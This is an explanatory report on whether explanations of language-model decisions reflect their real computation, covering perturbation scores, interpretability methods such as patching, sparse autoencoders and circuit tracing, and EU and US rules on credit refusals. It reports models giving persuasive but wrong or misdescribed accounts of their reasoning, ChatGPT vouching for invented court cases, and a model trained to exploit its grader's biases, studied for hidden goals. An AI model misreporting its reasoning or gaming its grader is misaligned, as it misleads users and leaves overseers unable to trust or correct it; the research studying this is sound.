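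$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big], \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If changing the age leads to a different advisor in two of three replies, age has a necessity of 0.67. If age alone leads to the original advisor in one of three replies, its sufficiency is 0.33.

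Necessity and sufficiency scores show a difference that Shapley values miss. In the invented loan file with missed payments and a court judgment, each sentence had a Shapley value of 0.5 whether either one was enough for a refusal or both were needed. If either is enough, each sentence has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If both are needed, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

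Pawar and colleagues report results for eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the averages:

| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
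| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

With three factors, swapping two adjacent factors in a perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average near 0.35 is therefore better than a random ranking but worse than if every explanation had one such swap. Results differed greatly between models. On prompt risk, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Haiku 4.5, whose ranking was practically uninformative.

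The first factor listed in an explanation usually mattered to the decision. For advisor choice, its average necessity was 0.731, compared with 0.583 for the second factor and 0.482 for the third. But the strongest factor missing from the explanation averaged 0.698. For prompt risk, jailbreak attempts (efforts to bypass a model's safety rules) appeared most often in the models' explanations, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more, so a reviewer who relied on the explanations would watch for the wrong category.

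More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors. The share of advisor explanations that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. But more reasoning didn't consistently improve the order of the factors. Asking models to imagine changed inputs, or to criticise and revise their explanations, didn't reliably improve the match with necessity either.

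The 57.6% figure overstates the problem because it compares the strongest of 15 uncited factors with the weakest of three cited ones. Suppose each factor is equally likely to have a necessity of 1, meaning that changing it always changes the advisor, or 0, meaning that it never does. If a model cited three factors at random, there would be an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one had a necessity of 0, and some uncited factor would almost certainly have a necessity of 1. Pawar and colleagues accept that the smaller number of alternatives partly explains the lower figures for prompt risk. They also found that, in advisor choice, the three cited factors and the three strongest uncited ones had nearly the same average necessity, at 0.584 and 0.561.

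### Effects and rerun variation

The scores don't separate a factor's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Pawar and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting. A necessity score counts every reply that differs from the original decision, whatever the cause. The study reports no baseline for how often the decision changes when the unaltered profile is sent again.

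Suppose a model picks a different advisor in 10% of reruns even when nothing has changed, and each rerun is independent. A factor with no influence then has a 27% chance of scoring at least 0.33 in three trials. Among 15 such factors, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. If the weakest cited factor scores 0, a factor with no influence will therefore almost certainly score higher. The original decision also comes from a single run, and if that run produced an unusual choice, nearly every factor will look necessary because later replies will tend to return to the usual one.

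In one of the study's controls, run on a subset of cases with two Claude models, the researchers replaced a risky passage with a different wording of the same kind of risk. The rating should have stayed about the same, but it changed in roughly 31% of trials for each of the first, second and third factors. Switching to a different kind of risk changed it in 71% of trials for the first factor, so much of that factor's effect is probably real. But in the main experiment the third factor had an average necessity of only 0.224, which is hard to tell apart from sensitivity to wording and chance. Any one-point change in the rating counts as a different decision, so even small fluctuations can look like an effect.

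This kind of noise tends to weaken correlations, so the models' explanations may be somewhat better than the correlations of 0.349 and 0.431 imply. As with deletion tests, the solution is to rerun the unaltered input as often as the altered one and compare the two rates. Measuring sufficiency also requires a baseline, taken from a profile with every field blank. If a model recommends the same popular advisor for blank profiles, every field will look sufficient for the clients who get that advisor.

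### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

People may trust an answer more because it comes with reasons, even if the answer is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies from 2026, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its prediction was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues named this effect *adversarial helpfulness* in 2025. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that the effect may make users worse at noticing errors. Part of the cause may be that developers train models to write coherent, helpful text and that models tend to agree with their users.

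Sarkar describes a case in which lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. Sarkar also cites psychology research showing that people are more easily persuaded when a request comes with additional information, even if the information is irrelevant.

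Admoni and colleagues found that the answer and the explanation relied on the same words about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so a match between them doesn't help identify such errors.

Sarkar proposes that software label these texts as arguments for and against an answer and state that they don't explain how the model produced it. *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly recommends that doctors and other decision-makers treat them as arguments to assess. For example, a loan officer can check payment records to see whether an applicant missed two payments, but the records don't show whether the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had paid on time.

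## Can looking inside the model explain the output?

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong because nothing forces its words to match its computation. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies that computation directly, through the model's weights and *activations*, the numbers the network produces as it processes a prompt. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from local explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, which explain individual outputs.

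For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, while layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each list separately. The numbers come without labels, so researchers need experiments to find out what they represent. Three techniques are widely used, and each answers a different question from SHAP:

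| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | One prompt and altered copies of it | A score for each piece of the prompt | How much did this piece move the output? |
| Activation patching | Two prompts | A score for each part of the network | Which parts carry the difference between the prompts? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A list of features, and which are active now | What does this internal state represent? |
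| Circuit tracing | One prompt and a trained replacement model | A graph leading from the prompt to one token | By what steps did the prompt lead to this token? |

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". An engineer could pair this with a version in which Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John".

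1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the output score, here the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Run it on the second prompt and save the internal states.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one part of the network, such as an attention layer at the last token, with its saved state from the second run.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the second answer, then repeat for other parts.

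Suppose the output score is +3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second, and patching one layer lowers the first score to −1. The patch moves the score 4 of the 6 points between the prompts, so this layer carries much of the information about who gave the apple.

Patching measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. If two loan files differ only in whether the applicant missed a payment, patching can locate the layers that carry the payment history, but it can't rank that history against a court judgment that appears in both files. The choice of second prompt therefore matters as much for patching as the removal rule does for SHAP.

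Researchers also use patching to find a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. They keep the circuit's own states, patch everything outside it and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the output score with only the circuit left intact, $m(N)$ the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything patched. If the three scores are 2.4, 3 and −3, the circuit recovers 5.4 / 6 = 90% of the behaviour. This is a retention test like those for attributions, with parts of the network in place of sentences.

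Patching is also a perturbation, and it can put the network into a state that no text would produce. Some versions set a component to zero or add noise, which is the internal equivalent of an off-distribution input. Mueller and colleagues mainly use states from real prompts, so each patched component takes a value that real text can produce. The combination of patched and unpatched components can still be unnatural, because the rest of the network is processing a different sentence.

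Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts one such dispute. Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that their explanation still let them predict and control the model's behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to control the model, but an applicant who asks why the model refused them a loan wants to know which pathway it used.

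### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has numbers and represents each as a direction, which is a pattern across many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network trained to recover these directions.

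1. Run the language model on a large body of text and collect the activations from one layer.
2. Train an encoder that turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero.
3. Train a decoder at the same time to rebuild the original activation from those few nonzero values.
4. Read the passages in which a feature is most active, and give it a label such as "late payment".
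5. For a new prompt, list the features that are active.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formulas. The SAE approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its feature value $z_j$, and training minimises the average of a two-part loss:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

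The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2.1, 2.1), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can rebuild the activation with values of 2.1 for each of the first two features, or with a value of 3 for the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is proportional to 4.2 for the first and to 3 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

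Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An SAE could easily miss a rare concept that decides one person's case.

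They then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions in which one component was random or had to stay close to its random starting point. These versions nearly matched the normal SAEs on three standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
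| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

So a good score on these tests doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. But the results don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because the rest of each partly random version was still trained. In one version, the directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning.

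In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The test set included jailbreak techniques that weren't in the training data. For comparison, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the raw activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

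As a result, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they don't consider SAEs useless. SAE features had quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the probe could otherwise have used to tell the two apart. The probe's success is also limited as an explanation because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, a probe shows that information is present in an activation but not that the model uses it.

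Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a concept inside a model, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They changed the concept's internal representation and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. SAE features located concepts no better than the model's unprocessed activations. The best method, distributed alignment search, requires the user to specify the concept in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark improved on these results with nonlinear methods. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on nationality would therefore do better with a targeted method. SAEs may be more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

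### Circuit tracing

An SAE can list the concepts in one internal state but doesn't show the steps from those concepts to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for mapping those steps. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin".

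1. Train a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts what the MLP layers will produce from what goes into them. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Put these features in place of the MLP layers, which gives a *replacement model* with more readable parts.
3. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce.
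4. Calculate the strength of each link as the activation of the earlier feature times its weight on the later one.
5. Remove weak links and group related features by hand, for example into "Texas" and "say a capital".
6. Suppress or swap these groups in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state.

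The method finds the total influence of one feature on another by adding up all the paths between them. CAGE uses the same formula, but it can only follow steps that the model has written down, and "Texas" appears nowhere in this text.

After step 3, the replacement model matches the original's output exactly for that prompt, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested a replacement without error nodes, using a smaller, 18-layer model. It chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time on a varied set of prompts that excluded easily predicted tokens. For Haiku, the features' reconstruction error was 21.7%.

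Experiments on the original model are a better test of the graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a graph easier to confirm.

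### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The graph shows a different method, in which two groups of features work in parallel:

- **A rough estimate.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate one for a sum near 92.
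- **An exact last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate one for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the table of one-digit sums.

The two results then combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is still in the nineties but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. They warn against reading too much into such details. The experiments are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for the exact role of each feature.

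The model describes a valid way to add the numbers, so its description could help a person check the answer. But an engineer who relied on it to understand the model would look for the wrong kind of error. In the simplified picture above, the model doesn't carry digits, so the error would come from a bad estimate instead. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten.

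Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while the features that do the addition develop separately during training. Sarkar had used carrying the one as an example when he argued that language models can't explain themselves, and the internal features support his argument in this case.

SHAP couldn't have shown how the model adds the two numbers. The answer depends on both, so they get equal scores whether the model carries the one or combines an estimate of the sum with a last digit. The scores correctly describe how the inputs affect the answer, but not how the model computes it.

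For a hospital, the intermediate steps may matter more than they do in arithmetic. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests. They asked Haiku for one more symptom to check, and it suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the suggestion. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, for which features had also been active. SHAP could have scored the pregnancy and the blood pressure, but not the unstated diagnosis. This was a textbook case, and the graph for a patient with suspected heart disease was much less clear.

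### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On an ordinary complaint or loan file, the method will therefore probably fail more often than it succeeds.

It also took a lot of work. A trained analyst could usually understand a graph within one to two hours, but needed more time for experiments to confirm that understanding. Anthropic put the total at a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at one to two hours per graph, a complete analysis of a 100-token letter would take 100 to 200 hours. The analyst could trace a few decisive tokens instead, but would first have to find them. In the invented refusal letter, the payment history had its influence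 at "regret", well before "refused".

Ameisen and colleagues describe three kinds of gap:

- **Attention.** The graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.
- **Unexplained activity.** Error nodes can hide the whole mechanism. In a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
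- **Inactive features.** Sometimes an answer depends on a feature that stayed silent. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which familiar names suppress. If that suppression happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer, but a graph of active features doesn't show the silent one.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the first gap four months later by adding explanations of attention to the graphs. The third gap resembles SHAP's inability to score a missing proof of income.

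Developers also want to use these methods to look for hidden goals and deception in their models. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it. Features for those biases were active in every conversation, even on unrelated topics. A 2025 note on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, is about AI agents that use interpretability tools to audit models. Lindsey and colleagues caution that failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method has a significant chance of missing one. Similarly, in a discrimination audit, a graph without a "nationality" feature wouldn't rule out discrimination.

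### Different circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler rules. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

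The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a program to try every possible circuit. The program found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical rules, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other. Starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them also failed to identify a single explanation, because both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

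Results from a network this small may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would need to show why. Their evidence is mixed. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, and language models learn many tasks.

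Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If an engineer wants to predict or change the model's behaviour, any circuit that supports accurate predictions may be good enough. Uniqueness matters more when a company tells someone *the* reason for a decision. A lender could find two circuits that reproduce the same refusal, one relying on payment history and the other on postcode. Choosing the more presentable one would be no better than choosing among conflicting SHAP charts.

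Further experiments can rule out some candidates. The Texas-to-California swap was a stronger test than checking whether a circuit could produce "Austin", because it tested a prediction of a new answer. Benchmarks such as MIB can also show which methods find circuits that perform better in tests. On MIB, the best methods estimated each component's effect or learned which components to leave out. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports further gains from combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable. MIB's tasks have short answers, such as a name, a number or the letter of an option, so the results don't show how well the methods would explain a page of advice.

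### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train a model so that its explanations are reliable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 by the company Guide Labs, presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement.** The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal concept. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output score and $\Delta$ the observed one, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ must stay within a stated tolerance.
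- **Validity.** The change must be of a kind that the model's training covered.

By this standard, SHAP on an ordinary language model fails on validity because the model was never trained to handle gaps in text. SAEs fail on agreement because a feature that helps reconstruct an activation may not affect the output.

Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for removed words because it learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so a mask represents an unknown word. Masking "not" in "The applicant has not missed a payment" hides that word without reversing the sentence's meaning.

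For agreement, the model passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts just before it chooses a token. The system that labelled the training text used more than 33,000 concepts. The raw score of a candidate token $y$ is then a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "refused" is 4.0, of which "missed payments" contributes 2.5, "formal letters" 0.9 and the remainder 0.6. Switching off "missed payments" should lower the score to 1.5, and an engineer can run the model to check. With an ordinary model, this check would depend on an SAE having found a suitable feature.

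Interpretability seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That difference makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from interpretability. Experiments with and without the concept layer are more informative. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount. It accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B. But Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and projections to their size remain untested.

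The design also leaves some familiar problems unsolved. The sum explains the last step, from concepts to token, but not how the earlier layers produced the concepts. The paper says it doesn't offer complete transparency. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept might carry hidden information about gender, in which case its score would be numerically correct but misleading. The model scores input tokens by masking them one at a time, so the scores can still miss two reasons that are each sufficient for the output.

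### Who has the weights?

All three techniques for ordinary models require reading the activations, and patching also requires overwriting them. A company that can only reach a model through an API can run TokenSHAP or delete sentences from a prompt, but it can't patch a layer, train an SAE or draw a circuit, however many calls it pays for.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can in principle do all of this. Anthropic has supported the release of an open-source library for finding circuits. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours, using a single graphics processor. But the models they studied had at most 8 billion parameters, and they looked at only one layer at a time. Most lenders and hospitals also don't have the staff needed to interpret and test the features.

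Only the provider of a closed commercial model can examine its internals, unless it gives someone else access. But the provider doesn't normally have the deployer's test cases, and a general study of the model may not cover a particular lender's instructions and files. To explain a specific refusal, the provider would need the exact prompt, including any personal data in it, and the version of the model that wrote the letter. The deployer would then have difficulty checking the provider's evidence, because repeating the experiment also requires the model's weights.

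## What do laws and supervisors require?

The main EU and US rules on explaining automated decisions don't require a company to use SHAP or LIME, or to look inside its model. They differ in what a company must explain and to whom. A lender may have to give a rejected applicant the reasons for one decision, while the provider of its AI system must give the lender instructions for using it. Bank supervisors mostly want evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. An attribution that helps meet one of these requirements can be useless for another.

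### Explaining one decision in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people the right to have the deployer explain what part an AI system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI in medical devices falls under a separate list, Annex I, so a patient can't use Article 86 unless the system is also in Annex III.

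A lender might explain that a language model summarised the file and rated it high risk, that a loan officer read the rating and refused the loan, and that the main elements were two missed payments and a court judgment. The lender can confirm most of this from its own records. It needs to know what influenced the model's rating only to confirm the main elements, and only to the extent that the officer relied on the rating.

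It is less clear which systems the right covers today. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept *Article 113*'s general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus also amended Article 111(2), which deals with high-risk systems in service before Chapter III starts to apply. The Act covers the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly on or after that date.

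For Annex III systems, the date is 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts a lender whose credit model is in service today, until the model's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but for now an applicant could find that the right is in force but doesn't cover the system that refused the loan. Lenders also lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them.

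BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants Article 86 explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. This requires more than a list of main elements, because an applicant contesting a refusal needs to know whether correcting an error in the file would change the outcome.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may already entitle the applicant to something like this. Its Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Scholars have long disputed how much this right covers, and *The Right to Explanation* (2025) interprets the GDPR as mainly granting rights to information, not to a detailed explanation.

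The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's creditworthiness too low. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

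The Court's suggestion resembles the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues proposed for tabular models, which is to choose a change to the input and run the model with it. This requires neither SHAP scores nor access to the weights. A deployer with only API access can replace "two missed payments" with "no missed payments" and count how often the model still refuses.

According to AlgoSoc, the EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that an automated step can itself count as a decision under the GDPR if it plays a determining role in the final one. A company therefore can't necessarily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign the decision letter. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most when a person makes the decision and an AI system's output is one of several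 inputs.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Law360 lists these notices, along with similar ones under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, among the legal requirements that a bank's use of AI can trigger. Regulation B requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

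The commentary comes closer than the EU texts to naming a method. For credit scoring systems, it has long described two acceptable ways to pick the reasons, while leaving lenders free to use others that give similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other the average of those who reached the passing score or slightly exceeded it. These invented figures show that the choice matters:

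| | Payment history | Income | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Shortfall | **20** | 15 | 2 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 28 | 31 | 11 |
| Shortfall | 8 | **16** | 1 |

The main reason for the refusal is payment history in one comparison and income in the other, and the lender may use either comparison. In a scorecard that adds up points, the shortfalls from the all-applicant average are the applicant's SHAP scores with the sign reversed. SHAP therefore fits this duty well for the kind of model the commentary was written for. A language model that reads a loan file assigns no points to factors, so the lender has nothing to subtract and must first establish which facts in the file affected the refusal.

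The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in Circular 2023-03. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a vendor's compliance guide from April, summarises the circular as requiring specific, accurate reasons however complex the model is, and treats it as still in effect. The guide is weak evidence of the circular's official status, which a lender should confirm with the bureau. Even if the bureau withdrew the circular, Regulation B would still require specific reasons, because the circular only interprets that duty.

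### Instructions for the deployer

A deployer has to understand a system's output before it can explain it to a customer. Article 13 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers also have to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight.

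Article 13 is less strict about explanations. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such function could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output. If a system writes "high risk", an account of what the label means and how often it is right might help a loan officer more than a chart of word scores.

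Article 13 does not mention any explanation method. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to several of the article's paragraphs as one way for providers to comply. The suggestion is reasonable for an engineer, but a compliance officer who copies it into a checklist could make an optional technique look like a legal requirement.

*Article 26* requires deployers to use high-risk systems according to these instructions. Under a paragraph reproduced by activeMind.legal, deployers that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that a high-risk AI system was involved. This notice does not give reasons for the decision. Articles 13 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

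The same company can be both provider and deployer. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own loan assistant on a commercial language model would fit this definition and have to write the instructions itself. It could report how the assistant performed on its own test files, but it would depend on the model's maker for information about the model's internals.

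### Evidence for bank supervisors

Supervisors want to know whether a bank has good grounds for relying on a system at all. This is a broader question than an applicant's, and explaining one refusal does little to answer it. Mondaq reports that in 2022 an official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told Congress that explainability was the extent to which a bank's personnel understand and can explain outcomes. On this definition, a model can be explainable even if customers could not follow the explanation.

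In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers validation, which includes checking that a model is conceptually sound and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's gradient-boosted credit model, for which SHAP scores can be exact, but not a language model that writes refusal letters.

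The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It can still influence banks, because the OCC's rule on guidance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets examiners refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. An opinion article in American Banker supported removing a framework that didn't fit language models, but warned of a risk in putting nothing in its place.

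In November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that partly fills the gap. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from that autumn, but the term covers the same systems as before. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and lists credit decisions among the uses. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises nine factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use, including the consequences of the decision, whether someone can reverse it, and the system's autonomy and explainability.

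A bank might therefore respond to poor explainability by adding controls, such as human review of each refusal, without ruling the system out. Good explainability also doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts, although the simple agent would presumably be much easier to explain.

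Like the April guidance, the framework contains no enforceable standards. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The framework acknowledges that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, so banks must still give reasons for denying credit. But applicants can rarely tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, so they depend on examiners to check.

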